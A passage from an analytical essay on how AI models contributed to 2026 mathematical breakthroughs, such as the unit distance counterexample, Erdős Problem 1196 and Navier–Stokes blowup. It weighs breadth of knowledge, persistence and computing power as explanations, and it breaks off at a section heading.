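Step 4 needs infinitely many fields of growing degree whose root discriminants stay bounded, and 101 must split completely in all of them. In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich found a way to build infinite towers of fields, each containing the one before, with bounded root discriminants. The symmetries of the whole tower form a group, and if the group is infinite, so is the tower. By their theorem, a group of the relevant kind is infinite if it has $d$ generators and at most $d^2/4$ relations. In the simplified proof the group has 5 generators. Forcing 101 to split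 adds one relation, bringing the total to at most 6, below the limit of $25/4=6.25$. The root discriminants never exceed $2\cdot3\cdot5\cdot7\cdot11\cdot13\cdot17=510{,}510$.

With these choices the proof gives an exponent of about $1+6.24\times10^{-38}$. The exponent is so close to 1 because Alon and colleagues chose $k$ barely large enough for the argument to work. Tripling $k$ would raise the excess over 1 to about $3\times10^{-20}$.

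Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, sharpened every step and reached an exponent of 1.014. A blog post, *Improving the lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), changed parts of Sawin's argument to get about 1.0317. Its author at first called the result tentative but later added that the proof seemed sound after independent verification. The true exponent could still be anywhere between about 1.0317 and 4/3.

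The new construction doesn't improve on a square grid for small sets. Understanding AI used a similar method to build a set of 1,345 points and got 5,916 unit distances, while a square grid of only 1,296 points has 7,632. Sawin's bound overtakes Erdős's only when $n$ has around $10^{21}$ digits, judging by the leading terms of both formulas, so nobody could have found the counterexample by drawing points or searching for good arrangements on a computer.

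### What was already in print

Nearly every ingredient had appeared before, mostly in work with no connection to distances in the plane.

| Ingredient | Earlier use |
|---|---|
| Treating the grid as Gaussian integers | the standard reading of Erdős's construction |
| Counting numbers of absolute value 1 in one fixed field | several papers, including one from 2025 |
| Applying the pigeonhole principle to classes of ideals built from split primes | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, 2007, to study class groups |
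| Endless towers with bounded root discriminant | Golod and Shafarevich, 1964 |
| Making chosen primes split throughout a tower | Hajir and Maire, 2001; Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, 2021 |
| Making lattices from such towers | error-correcting codes and sphere packings, from the 1980s onwards |

The new proof adapts some of these ideas. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh needed only one element from their pigeonhole argument, whereas the new proof needs exponentially many. High-dimensional lattices are a natural choice in coding theory, where the problems are themselves high-dimensional, but it is less obvious that they should help with points in a plane.

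Alon and colleagues call the growing degree of the fields a new ingredient, and the lemmas behind steps 3 and 5 the key novelty. However, growing degree had already been used in other combinatorial problems, such as sphere packing. The proof therefore mainly recombines known ideas, with a new step in how they fit together.

The two fields were also closer than the labels "geometry" and "number theory" suggest. Erdős's construction already relied on how primes split in the Gaussian integers, so number theory had been part of the problem since 1946. Someone who wanted to generalise his grid therefore had a reason to look at other number fields, though going from there to the towers was a larger step.

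The model's original proof was more complicated than the simplified one. It used many split primes instead of high powers of a single split prime, and built its tower on fields of degree 3 instead of using quadratic extensions. Sawin saw that one prime was enough, and Victor Wang suggested the quadratic extensions. Experts who knew the literature could thus improve the argument quickly once they had it.

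OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* reprints the model's own answer verbatim. The answer mentions Golod, Shafarevich and a few other names attached to standard theorems, but cites no papers. Human editors later added references, including the papers by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna on towers, but the edited list still omits Ellenberg and Venkatesh.

Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, complained that the paper didn't properly reference closely related earlier ideas. If a human author had omitted them, she says, readers would assume that the author hadn't known of them, but the model is "in some sense 'familiar' with all the previous work". Wang thinks the chain of thought suggests that the model used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Besides the problem of credit, the missing references make it harder to tell how much of the proof the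 model recalled and how much it worked out.

### How the model reached number fields

OpenAI used an AI-written prompt to ask the model for either a proof or a disproof, without saying which to expect. An automated grader marked the answer correct before any mathematician looked at it.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* objects that OpenAI didn't release the model's original output. OpenAI's proof paper now includes the original final answer, but OpenAI has released only a summary of the chain of thought, the more than 100-page *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*. The summary may be tidier than the original, so it is better evidence of which ideas the model tried than of exactly how it came to them.

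In the first few pages, the model works through Erdős's grid and then several alternatives. One takes the sums of all subsets of $d$ unit vectors in unrelated directions. These points form a projected cube with about $\tfrac12n\log_2n$ unit distances, fewer than the grid gives. Other alternatives use roots of unity or powers of $(3+4i)/5$. The model also considers methods for proving the conjecture and finds each too weak.

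On its sixth page, the summary notes that any arrangement can be replaced by one whose coordinates are algebraic numbers, though possibly of enormous degree. The degree looks like an obstacle at first, but the summary then suggests that it may be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples" and concludes that "Number fields deserve a closer look."

This fits the laboratory finding that models recall facts more easily once the chain of thought mentions a related fact. The summary had mostly covered geometry, with an occasional test of algebraic numbers, before it raised number fields as a source of counterexamples. Split primes, class groups and towers are standard topics in the study of number fields. But recalling the subject was not enough. The same page includes a warning that the drawbacks of using a larger field may cancel the gains, and the model soon goes back to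 trying other ideas. Arul Shankar, a number theorist among the nine, read the chain of thought as quick trials of many ideas from across mathematics, followed by methodical work once the model reached the crucial one.

Breadth also helped with checking. Late in the summary, the model cites a theorem that limits the number of unit distances when their directions come from a small enough multiplicative group. It checks the new construction against this theorem and finds no contradiction, because the construction's group is too large for the theorem to apply. A specialist in only one of the two fields might have needed a colleague's help with this check.

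Knowledge didn't guarantee success, though. Understanding AI reports that, according to an OpenAI chart, the model solved the problem only about half the time even with the largest budget. The weights were presumably the same in every attempt, so stored knowledge doesn't explain why some attempts succeeded and others failed. Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. That model evidently knew or could work out enough number theory, but needed help with where to look.

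### Why people had missed it

Bloom thinks that the counterexample went unfound for so long because a good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions at once:

1. spend significant time on the problem;
2. seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős always believed it;
3. believe that other number fields were promising enough to explore at length;
4. know enough class field theory (the part of number theory behind the towers) to recognise that existing results would supply the right fields.

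Only the fourth condition is directly about knowledge, and OpenAI notes that the relevant ideas were well known to algebraic number theorists. But people who meet the first condition tend not to meet the fourth, because someone who has spent years on discrete geometry has usually not spent them on class field theory. A model meets the fourth condition whichever problem it is working on. This is the best argument for breadth in this case, and it holds even if the model knows no more number theory than a number theorist does.

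The second and third conditions depend on belief and patience. The Mathematical Association of America's *AI Solves an 80-Year-Old Erdős Problem* considers these decisive. On that view, the model applied approaches that mathematicians had already written about, and contributed persistence and the hypothesis that Erdős was wrong. Shankar also has the impression that the model spent most of its chain of thought trying to build a counterexample, not to prove the conjecture.

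Two of the nine explain why even someone who tried number fields might have given up. The obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix a field, take the elements below a certain size and let that size grow. Sawin worked out that, in the leading terms, this gives exactly Erdős's bound for every field, whatever its degree. Someone who tried a field of degree 4, then 6, then 8 would see no improvement, and so would have no reason to try a sequence of fields. The gain appears only if one keeps the size and the primes fixed while the degree grows.

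Jacob Tsimerman had actually looked for a counterexample. At the suggestion of Boris Alexeev, he briefly tried varying the number field while keeping its degree bounded. Increasing the degree did occur to him, but he describes it as "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often doesn't work out. One has to decide how large the primes should be, how large the region, and how much splitting to demand, and these choices affect each other. (Tsimerman later joined OpenAI, as Quanta Magazine reports.)

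Tsimerman's experience is the strongest evidence that breadth wasn't the only thing missing. He knew number theory, was looking for a disproof and had thought of raising the degree, so he came close to meeting all four of Bloom's conditions. But he hadn't spent long on the idea. He suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed.

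Timothy Gowers offers a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Imagine giving an expert the shortest set of hints from which they could reconstruct the proof. If the hints take $k$ bits to write down and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k+t,$$

because without any hints the expert could try all $2^k$ possible sequences. Ten bits would mean 1,024 sequences, which a patient solver could work through, while forty bits would mean about a trillion.

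For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. Gowers notes that this is nominally one bit of information but carries more, because experts thought the conjecture was true. If they had given it a 5% chance of being false, learning that it was false would have provided about 4.3 bits. The second hint would be to generalise Erdős's construction. Gowers asked Sawin for the third, and Sawin proposed trying number fields of increasing degree with prime ideals of bounded norm (in effect, a fixed set of small primes). Sawin thought this would allow substantial progress but probably not reduce the rest to an exercise.

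Gowers suspects that the whole sequence would still be fairly short. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem, on the number of different distances, would need quite a bit more, because it involved several surprising ideas. Nobody has calculated either length, and Gowers calls this wild speculation. But Ma's result is some evidence that the sequence for the unit distance problem is short, since a small hint was enough for a weaker model.

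The measure also separates breadth, which reduces the number of hints needed, from patience, which makes it possible to try the remaining ones. It assumes an expert who already knows the relevant papers or needs at most a reminder to look them up. A geometer who had never encountered class field towers would need hints covering much of a graduate course.

### Would a panel of experts have found it?

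Wood believes that people with the same expertise as the nine would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one a month earlier and spent as long on it as the nine later spent on the model's proof. But she says that without the proof, nobody had any particular reason to assemble such a group or look for a counterexample.

Wood's claim is plausible, but the panel it describes would start with several things that people had lacked. Asking experts to find a counterexample meets Bloom's first two conditions, and choosing number theorists meets the fourth. This setup also gives the panel Gowers's first hint and suggests the second, since there would be little reason to invite so many number theorists unless number theory looked promising. The panel would still have to meet Bloom's third condition and find Gowers's third hint. Tsimerman stopped at that point, and Sawin's calculation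 suggests that others would have been tempted to stop there too. A panel could have divided up the possibilities and kept going for longer than one person working briefly. But its members now know that the approach works, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a completed proof obvious.

Daniel Litt's explanation fits Wood's claim best. He suggests that well-known problems with short, clever solutions may remain unsolved because mathematicians fix on a wrong belief, or because the solution needs ideas from areas that few of them know. If so, he writes, the incentives to specialise "have cost us some high-quality science". On this account, mathematicians collectively had the knowledge already, as Wood's panel would have shown, but no one had combined it.

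Shankar gives the model more credit, calling it capable of "original ingenious ideas". Wood's claim doesn't contradict this, since an idea can be original even if a good panel would also have had it. Shankar also calls the proof very human. He points out that fixing the primes and varying the field is a familiar change of viewpoint in some parts of number theory, but that using a tower of fields is much less common. So the originality he sees is mostly in choosing an unusual version of known methods and making it work.

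If Wood is right, the model didn't need broader knowledge than a well-chosen group of people would have. Because of its breadth, nobody had to suspect beforehand that number theorists should work on the problem.

The model may not have needed to know many fields. The geometry in the proof consists of counting lattice points, comparing volumes and projecting, which number theorists do routinely. A model trained only on number theory might have found the same construction if someone had given it the problem. But anyone dividing Erdős's problems among specialist models would probably have given this one to the geometry model.

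### The sum-product conjecture and other problems

Later work on another conjecture associated with Erdős gives some idea of how well experts do once they have the hint. The sum-product conjecture concerns the number of different sums and the number of different products that pairs of members of a finite set $A$ of numbers can produce. The numbers from 1 to 10 produce only 19 sums but 42 products, while the first ten powers of 2 produce only 19 products but 55 sums. The conjecture says that the larger of the two counts is always close to the maximum, meaning that for every $\varepsilon>0$ it is at least $|A|^{2-\varepsilon}$ once $A$ is large enough.

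Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026). Like the unit distance counterexample, their sets come from number fields whose degree grows, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the set's size. Most earlier work on the sum-product problem had used geometry and combinatorics, with no number theory. By 31 May, eleven days after OpenAI's announcement, Bloom had explained both counterexamples together in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (2026). The original conjecture, for whole numbers, remains open.

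Bloom had already thought about the sum-product problem quite a bit and was surprised by the answer. He told New Scientist, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, that once you know something might be possible, "you're willing to try a bit harder". His remark supports the part of Wood's claim about belief, since the experts moved fast once they thought a counterexample might exist. It supports the claim as a whole less strongly, because by then the experts also had a worked example of the method, and Wood's panel would have had to find the method for itself.

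Lemley and Chew (2026) later proved in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* that this kind of construction can't produce a counterexample in any fixed number field. The degree of the field therefore has to grow, much as in Sawin's account of the unit distance problem. In both problems, someone who explored one number field at a time would have found no counterexample, however many fields they tried.

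Models could also follow up the idea. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) describes an agent, built on a publicly available model, that produced disproofs. The paper's human author then checked them. The paper appeared in July, after the human disproof was public, so it is weaker evidence that models can make discoveries than the unit distance result is. The same month, *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) used similar number fields on another problem in geometry.

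The method doesn't work for every distance problem. Sawin tried to adapt it to the problem of finding the fewest different distances that $n$ points can have, which Guth and Katz had nearly solved. In the unit distance problem, each suitable prime ideal at least doubles the number of combinations, which is enough to outweigh the loss from a larger discriminant. In the different distances problem, an ideal of norm $p$ improves the count only by a factor of about $1+1/p$, and the loss from forcing enough primes to behave as required is much greater than the gain. He found a similar obstacle for unit distances in three dimensions.

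## The most famous results of 2026 and where their ideas came from

The unit distance proof fits the argument from breadth fairly well but is only one case. In 2026 models also helped to settle several even better-known questions. For each, it helps to ask which known ideas the proof used, which fields they came from, what step was new, and how much human guidance and computation the proof required. For some of the results there is little evidence on these points, because the companies published little about how their models worked.

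### Problem 1196 and Markov chains

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do the numbers from 11 to 20. Number theorists usually measure the size of a primitive set $A$ by the sum

$$f(A)=\sum_{a\in A}\frac{1}{a\log a}.$$

In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that this sum can't be much larger than 1 if every member of $A$ is large. This is Problem 1196 in Bloom's collection. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best earlier bound was about 1.399. That bound came from Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician and one of the paper's eight authors.

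In April 2026 Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). The model found a proof in about 80 minutes and spent another 30 writing it up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

The proof uses the von Mangoldt function $\Lambda(q)$, which equals $\log p$ if $q$ is a power of a prime $p$, and 0 otherwise. Its values at the divisors of $n$ add up to $\log n$, so we can define a random step that divides $n$ by $q$ with probability $\Lambda(q)/\log n$. From 12, the step divides by 2, 4 or 3, with probabilities of about 28%, 28% and 44%. Repeating the step gives a random walk down to 1. The walk is a Markov chain, meaning that each step depends only on the current number.

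Every number on the walk divides the ones before it, so a walk can't visit two members of a primitive set. Alexeev and colleagues also give a version with flows instead of probabilities, which makes it easier to see where the bound of 1 comes from:

1. Imagine water running from each number to its smaller divisors in the proportions above, with an amount $1/(n\log n)$ passing through each $n$. For large $n$, the inflow and outflow nearly balance.
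2. Suppose every member of $A$ is at least $x$. No water passes through two members of $A$, and all of it eventually runs down below $x$. So $f(A)$ is at most about the total amount that crosses from numbers of at least $x$ to numbers below $x$.
3. Each $m$ below $x$ receives about $1/(m\log x)$ of this water. The sum of $1/m$ over all such $m$ is about $\log x$, so the total is about 1.

Both ingredients are well known. Analytic number theorists routinely use the von Mangoldt function, and Markov chains are undergraduate material. Combinatorialists had already used random chains to prove a classical bound on families of sets in which no set contains another.

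Earlier work on primitive sets used a method from a 1935 paper by Erdős, which amounts to repeatedly dividing a number by its largest prime factor (12, 4, 2, 1). Alexeev and colleagues note that this is also a chain, but one without randomness. For a wider class of sets that suits the old chain, the conjectured bound of 1 is wrong by a factor of about 1.78. Specialists who kept using the old chain therefore had a method poorly suited to proving that bound for primitive sets.

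Accounts of the earlier attempts differ. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that people had begun by translating the problem into probability theory, while the model kept to the original language and still found a link to probability. Physics World attributes the probabilistic framing to Erdős himself. In both accounts, specialists had all started from the probabilistic version, unlike the model. Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention".

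Terence Tao wrote on the Erdős site that the proof revealed a previously undescribed connection between Markov processes and the "anatomy of integers" (how whole numbers break up into factors). He thought this would be a meaningful contribution well beyond the one problem. By May Tao, Lichtman, Price and others had used the method to prove another conjecture from 1966 and to shorten Lichtman's proof of a third. Daniel Litt, who had been unimpressed by earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, called this one "reasonably interesting".

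The new step was to choose this chain. Lichtman had worked on primitive sets for years and certainly knew both ingredients, so greater knowledge doesn't explain the model's success. A better explanation is that the model didn't default to the field's usual way of starting a proof. Breadth may have contributed indirectly, since training across mathematics exposes a model to many ways to start, but that is a weaker claim than saying the model used facts the specialists didn't know.

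### The zeta function has no zeros above 7/8

The Riemann zeta function is the sum $1+1/2^s+1/3^s+\dots$, extended to complex numbers $s$ for which the sum has no value. The positions of its zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. The zeros that matter have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis of 1859 is that these real parts all equal 1/2. Until October 2026, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. A model at OpenAI then proved, in a 199-page paper, that none has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues explain that this limits the error in the predicted number of primes below $x$ to roughly $x^{7/8}$.

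One can restate the result using the Möbius function $\mu(n)$, which is 1 if $n$ is a product of an even number of different primes, $-1$ if the number is odd, and 0 if any prime divides $n$ more than once. For $n$ from 1 to 10 the values are 1, −1, −1, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0 and 1, which add up to −1. There are no zeros above 7/8 if and only if the sum up to $x$ never grows much faster than $x^{7/8}$.

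Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, describes how the proof bounds this sum. (Xie had an AI read 38 prominent results from the October release and compare their methods with the literature, so the verdicts on what is new are provisional.) The main steps are these:

1. Place the Möbius sum in a large family of similar sums, with extra weights that depend on sixth powers. Some members of the family are nearly copies of the original sum, so a bound on the family's average also controls the original.
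2. Apply Poisson summation, a standard transformation, and use an older identity to turn the Möbius function into cubic Gauss sums. For a prime $p$, the basic cubic Gauss sum is
$$\sum_{n=1}^{p}e^{2\pi i n^3/p}.$$
3. Cubic Gauss sums are also the coefficients of the cubic theta function, which has a great deal of symmetry. That symmetry turns the family based on sixth powers into one based on squares, for which number theorists already had a strong average bound.

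The theory of the cubic theta function dates from 1977. Roger Heath-Brown, and two decades later Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, studied cubic Gauss sums to settle a conjecture about how they add up (Quanta Magazine, 2022). Xie found no earlier use of the theta function's symmetry to bound Möbius sums.

A later paper shows how little of the machinery the basic idea needs. Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, gives a shorter proof of a weaker result, that there are no zeros above 599/600. It replaces the cubes with fourth powers and takes two of its main tools from published papers. Ji calculates one average, $I$, in two ways. If $S(X)$ is a smoothed sum of the Möbius kind and $K$ is a factor of known size, the calculations give

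$$I\approx K\,S(X)\qquad\text{and}\qquad |I|\lesssim K\,X^{575/576}.$$

Together they bound $S(X)$ by about $X^{575/576}$, and the errors hidden in the first formula weaken this to $X^{599/600}$. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) likewise summarises OpenAI's proof as a comparison of two descriptions of one average. This fits the original paper's modest claim to make two existing methods compatible.

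Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Mathematicians had long expected any such result to need new concepts. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that no one had ever imagined proving the quasi-Riemann hypothesis "without also getting RH".

The proof relies partly on techniques that Dunn and Radziwiłł developed. They knew those techniques better than anyone but hadn't applied them in this way. As with the unit distance problem, specialists may have had no reason to think the attempt was worthwhile. OpenAI says that the result didn't come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it used far more computing than the average of three hours. Without a full record of the run, outsiders can't tell whether the model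 found the connection early or after many failures, or how much people guided it.

### Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure that decides whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such procedure exists. The October release settled the same question for rational numbers (fractions), showing that no procedure exists for them either.

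The usual plan was to define the whole numbers within the fractions, using only the existence of solutions to equations. With such a definition, any procedure for deciding whether equations have solutions in fractions would give one for whole numbers, which the 1970 result rules out. But nobody had found such a definition, and a conjecture by Barry Mazur implies that none exists.

OpenAI's model avoided the obstacle. Its proof supposes that a procedure for fractions exists, and uses it to decide whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers by doing two things in parallel:

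1. Try whole numbers one after another. If the equation has a solution, this finds it.
2. Write down conditions on fractions that a whole-number solution would have to meet, and use the supposed procedure to test longer and longer finite lists of them. If a list has no solution in fractions, the equation has no solution in whole numbers.

The hard part is to prove that when there is no whole-number solution, some finite list must fail. Suppose they all pass. By the compactness theorem of mathematical logic, some enlarged number system then meets all the conditions at once. The conditions involve points on an elliptic curve, whose complexity grows with the square of a number attached to each point. Comparing two estimates of this complexity gives an inequality of the form

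$$B^2\le C\,B,$$

so the size $B$ of the supposed solution is at most the constant $C$. The solution must therefore consist of ordinary whole numbers after all, which is a contradiction.

Xie found no earlier proof with this overall plan and classifies it as new. The ingredients come from logic and the arithmetic of elliptic curves, two subjects far apart in most mathematicians' training. But people who work on Hilbert's tenth problem have combined them for decades, so the model didn't have to discover the connection. The proof also depends on two other new theorems from the same release, so not all of its ingredients were in the literature.

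The amount of computing was probably small. OpenAI made only two of the October results outside its standard procedure. One was the 7/8 result and the other concerned the Hodge conjecture, so the proof for Hilbert's tenth problem presumably took something like the average of three hours. (This doesn't count the work on the two theorems it uses.)

### Theorems borrowed from other fields

Some less famous results from the October release fit the argument from breadth better. One recurring pattern in Xie's survey is the use of an established theorem in a setting where nobody seems to have applied it before.

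One example is the proof that Thompson's group $F$, a much-studied group in algebra, isn't amenable. A group is amenable if it contains finite sets that barely change when all their members are multiplied by a given element. The proof uses a 1983 theorem about the geometry of infinite-dimensional spaces, which provides a continuous map $f$ from a ball to itself that moves every point by at least some fixed distance. It assigns a point of the ball to each group element in the finite set by applying $f$ to the average of the points assigned to related elements. If $F$ were amenable, certain averages would agree so closely that $f$ would barely move some point, which is impossible.

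In another example, the model proved a version of Chowla's conjecture, which is roughly that knowing whether $n$ has an even or odd number of prime factors doesn't help, on average, to predict the same for $n+1$. The proof used a 2009 theorem from computer science that simple circuits can't distinguish truly random bits from bits that are independent only in small groups.

In both cases a specialist could easily have been unaware of the theorem. The fields are less far apart for Thompson's group, because amenability has close ties to analysis, but few number theorists follow research on circuits. Xie chose the 38 results because their problems were prominent, so the survey doesn't show how common such borrowing is across the release.

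The finished papers may also understate how much the model drew on the literature. For a result about electrically charged gases, OpenAI published both the paper and a summary of the model's reasoning. The summary cites closely related work by Cheverry and Ibrahim six times, but the paper doesn't cite it at all. Most of the release has no such summary, so a missing citation is poor evidence that the model didn't use a source.

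### Navier–Stokes in September and November

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up" by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof that blowup can happen without an outside force.

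Buckmaster and Alpöge had also been working on fluids with an outside force. At the time of OpenAI's announcement, they published blowup results for several related equations, including the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, traces their work to earlier research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The approach builds a flow in stages, each adding a small, rapidly varying ripple to the existing flow. The flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple hardly affects the flow. Just before blowup, the ripple dominates the flow and the next stage begins. Earlier versions needed a rough outside force, and Tao calls the use of a perfectly smooth one a remarkable achievement. He also says the arguments contain significant AI input.

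*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement set off a debate over credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months couldn't have influenced its model.

Breadth of reading has little to do with this dispute, because a model can't learn unpublished work from the literature. If Buckmaster is right, people at OpenAI at least knew that the approach was promising. That alone is valuable because, as Bloom remarked about the sum-product conjecture, people try harder once they know that something might be possible. If OpenAI is right, its agents didn't need that hint, but there was still no distant field involved, because specialists in fluid equations already knew Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's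 programme.

The November proof took a different route. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, it was one of the routes that experts had expected to work. First, a computer finds an approximate flow that keeps repeating its own pattern at smaller scales and higher speeds. If each repetition takes, say, half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a finite time. The second step is to prove that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one. Similarly, $1.4142^2$ is very nearly 2 and $x^2$ rises steadily near 1.4142, so $\sqrt2$ must be close to 1.4142. The second step is much harder for a fluid, because the error can grow in infinitely many ways.

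In September another group had announced a promising numerical candidate for the Euler equations, found with a neural network. Tao called this approach the more mainstream one and warned that a rigorous proof might still take "enormous computational and theoretical effort". Alpöge and Buckmaster did that work for Navier–Stokes within about ten weeks, with heavy use of AI. Experts had already outlined the approach, so the AI probably contributed more by carrying out the work than by connecting separate literatures.

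### The Riemann hypothesis

Also on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the full Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to a larger family of functions. The proof ran to about 17 million lines in 175,187 Lean files. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that two independent checking programs accepted it within a day.

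The idea comes from a simpler setting, counting the solutions of an equation modulo a prime $p$, where mathematicians proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis in the 1940s. For example, the equation $y^2=x^3+x+1$ has 8 solutions modulo 5. For all but a few primes, its number of solutions differs from $p$ by at most $2\sqrt p$.

In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove such bounds. One builds a function of limited degree $D$ that is zero at each of the $N$ solutions. If it is zero to order $m$ at each of them, meaning that its first $m-1$ derivatives vanish there as well, then

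$$mN\le D,$$

because a function of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counted with their orders. A larger $m$ can therefore give a much better bound on $N$. The difficulty is that ordinary whole numbers have no obvious derivatives, so it wasn't clear what could play the part of $m$.

The new proof uses a chain of theta lifts, which carry automorphic forms (highly symmetric functions) from one group of symmetries to another. Each lift plays the role of one extra order of vanishing, and for a sum over primes up to $X$ the chain has about $\sqrt X$ lifts.

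Alpöge and Claude developed the argument over about six weeks. Alpöge chose Stepanov's method as the model and thought of combining two arguments that worked in a toy version of the problem. Claude proposed the length of the chain and supplied much of the technical knowledge of automorphic forms on larger groups, a subject Alpöge says he hasn't mastered. One would expect this division of labour if breadth matters, because Claude supplied knowledge that Alpöge lacked. A specialist in automorphic forms could have supplied it too, but only if Alpöge had known whom to ask and the specialist had believed in the plan.

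Tao's very early impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a set of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to automorphic forms. That would make it a striking example of breadth. But five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. The shorter version must include a proof of any deep theorem it uses, either in those lines or in a library they rely on, so the argument may need less modern theory than it first seemed to.

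Finding out where the ideas came from will take time. A Lean file shows which statements a proof depends on, but not which papers suggested them. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide that includes a census of the published results used in the Lean files. The draft reduces the argument's main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, expects the files to contain new links between branches of mathematics, but says no one yet knows where or what they are. Tao points out that in this case people can at least ask the human author.

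### Computation as a rival explanation

OpenAI's September run on Navier–Stokes used 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by a single agent. That is about 660,000 times as long as GPT-5.4 Pro took to find its proof for Problem 1196. With so many agents, a run can succeed even if each attempt is very unlikely to, and the agents can divide a long proof into many smaller estimates. The size of the run alone may therefore explain the result, without the breadth of literature the model can draw on.

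| Result | Human guidance | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1196 | problem statement only | about 80 minutes, plus 30 to write up |
| No zeros above 7/8 | unclear | unclear, but outside OpenAI's standard procedure |
| Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals | OpenAI's standard procedure | probably about 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | disputed | about 10,000 agents for 88 hours |
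| Navier–Stokes without one | two mathematicians | unclear |
| Riemann hypothesis | one mathematician, for about six weeks | unclear |

Computing power can't fully explain the results that were cheap to produce. In Problem 1196, the hard part was finding an unusual first step, and the rest of the proof takes less than a page. The proof for Hilbert's tenth problem rests on a new plan, so the model does not seem to have succeeded by laboriously working through estimates.

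Some of the easily obtained proofs may be due to luck, since people had been giving Erdős problems to models for months before Price's success, and OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems in October. Luck is a less likely explanation for Problem 1196, because the research group Arb Research obtained several more proofs of the same theorem from GPT-5.4.

Computing and breadth can also work together. Every agent in a team has the same knowledge in its weights, and more computing lets the team try more of it. A success that took a lot of computing is therefore hard to interpret, because a narrower model might have managed it with the same amount. A proof that took little computing and uses a theorem from a distant field is better evidence for breadth, since the model had little time to search for the theorem or reinvent it. By that standard, the proofs about Chowla's conjecture and Thompson's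 group, which OpenAI's model found under the standard procedure, are better evidence for breadth than the Navier–Stokes results.

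## What mathematicians conclude, and the question of new theory

Specialists can sometimes tell where the ideas in a proof came from because they recognize their field's techniques. Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with a layered object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. He used it in a recent paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended their work. When OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts in October 2026, Sauer found the trick and both papers in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Proofs and Prompts, a blog for mathematicians, published his account in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) two days after the release.

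This is good evidence that the model carried a technique from a few papers to distant problems, as the argument from breadth predicts. But mathematicians who looked through the release and found none of their own work had less reason to write in, so we can't tell from the collection how often this happened.

### A year of missed forecasts

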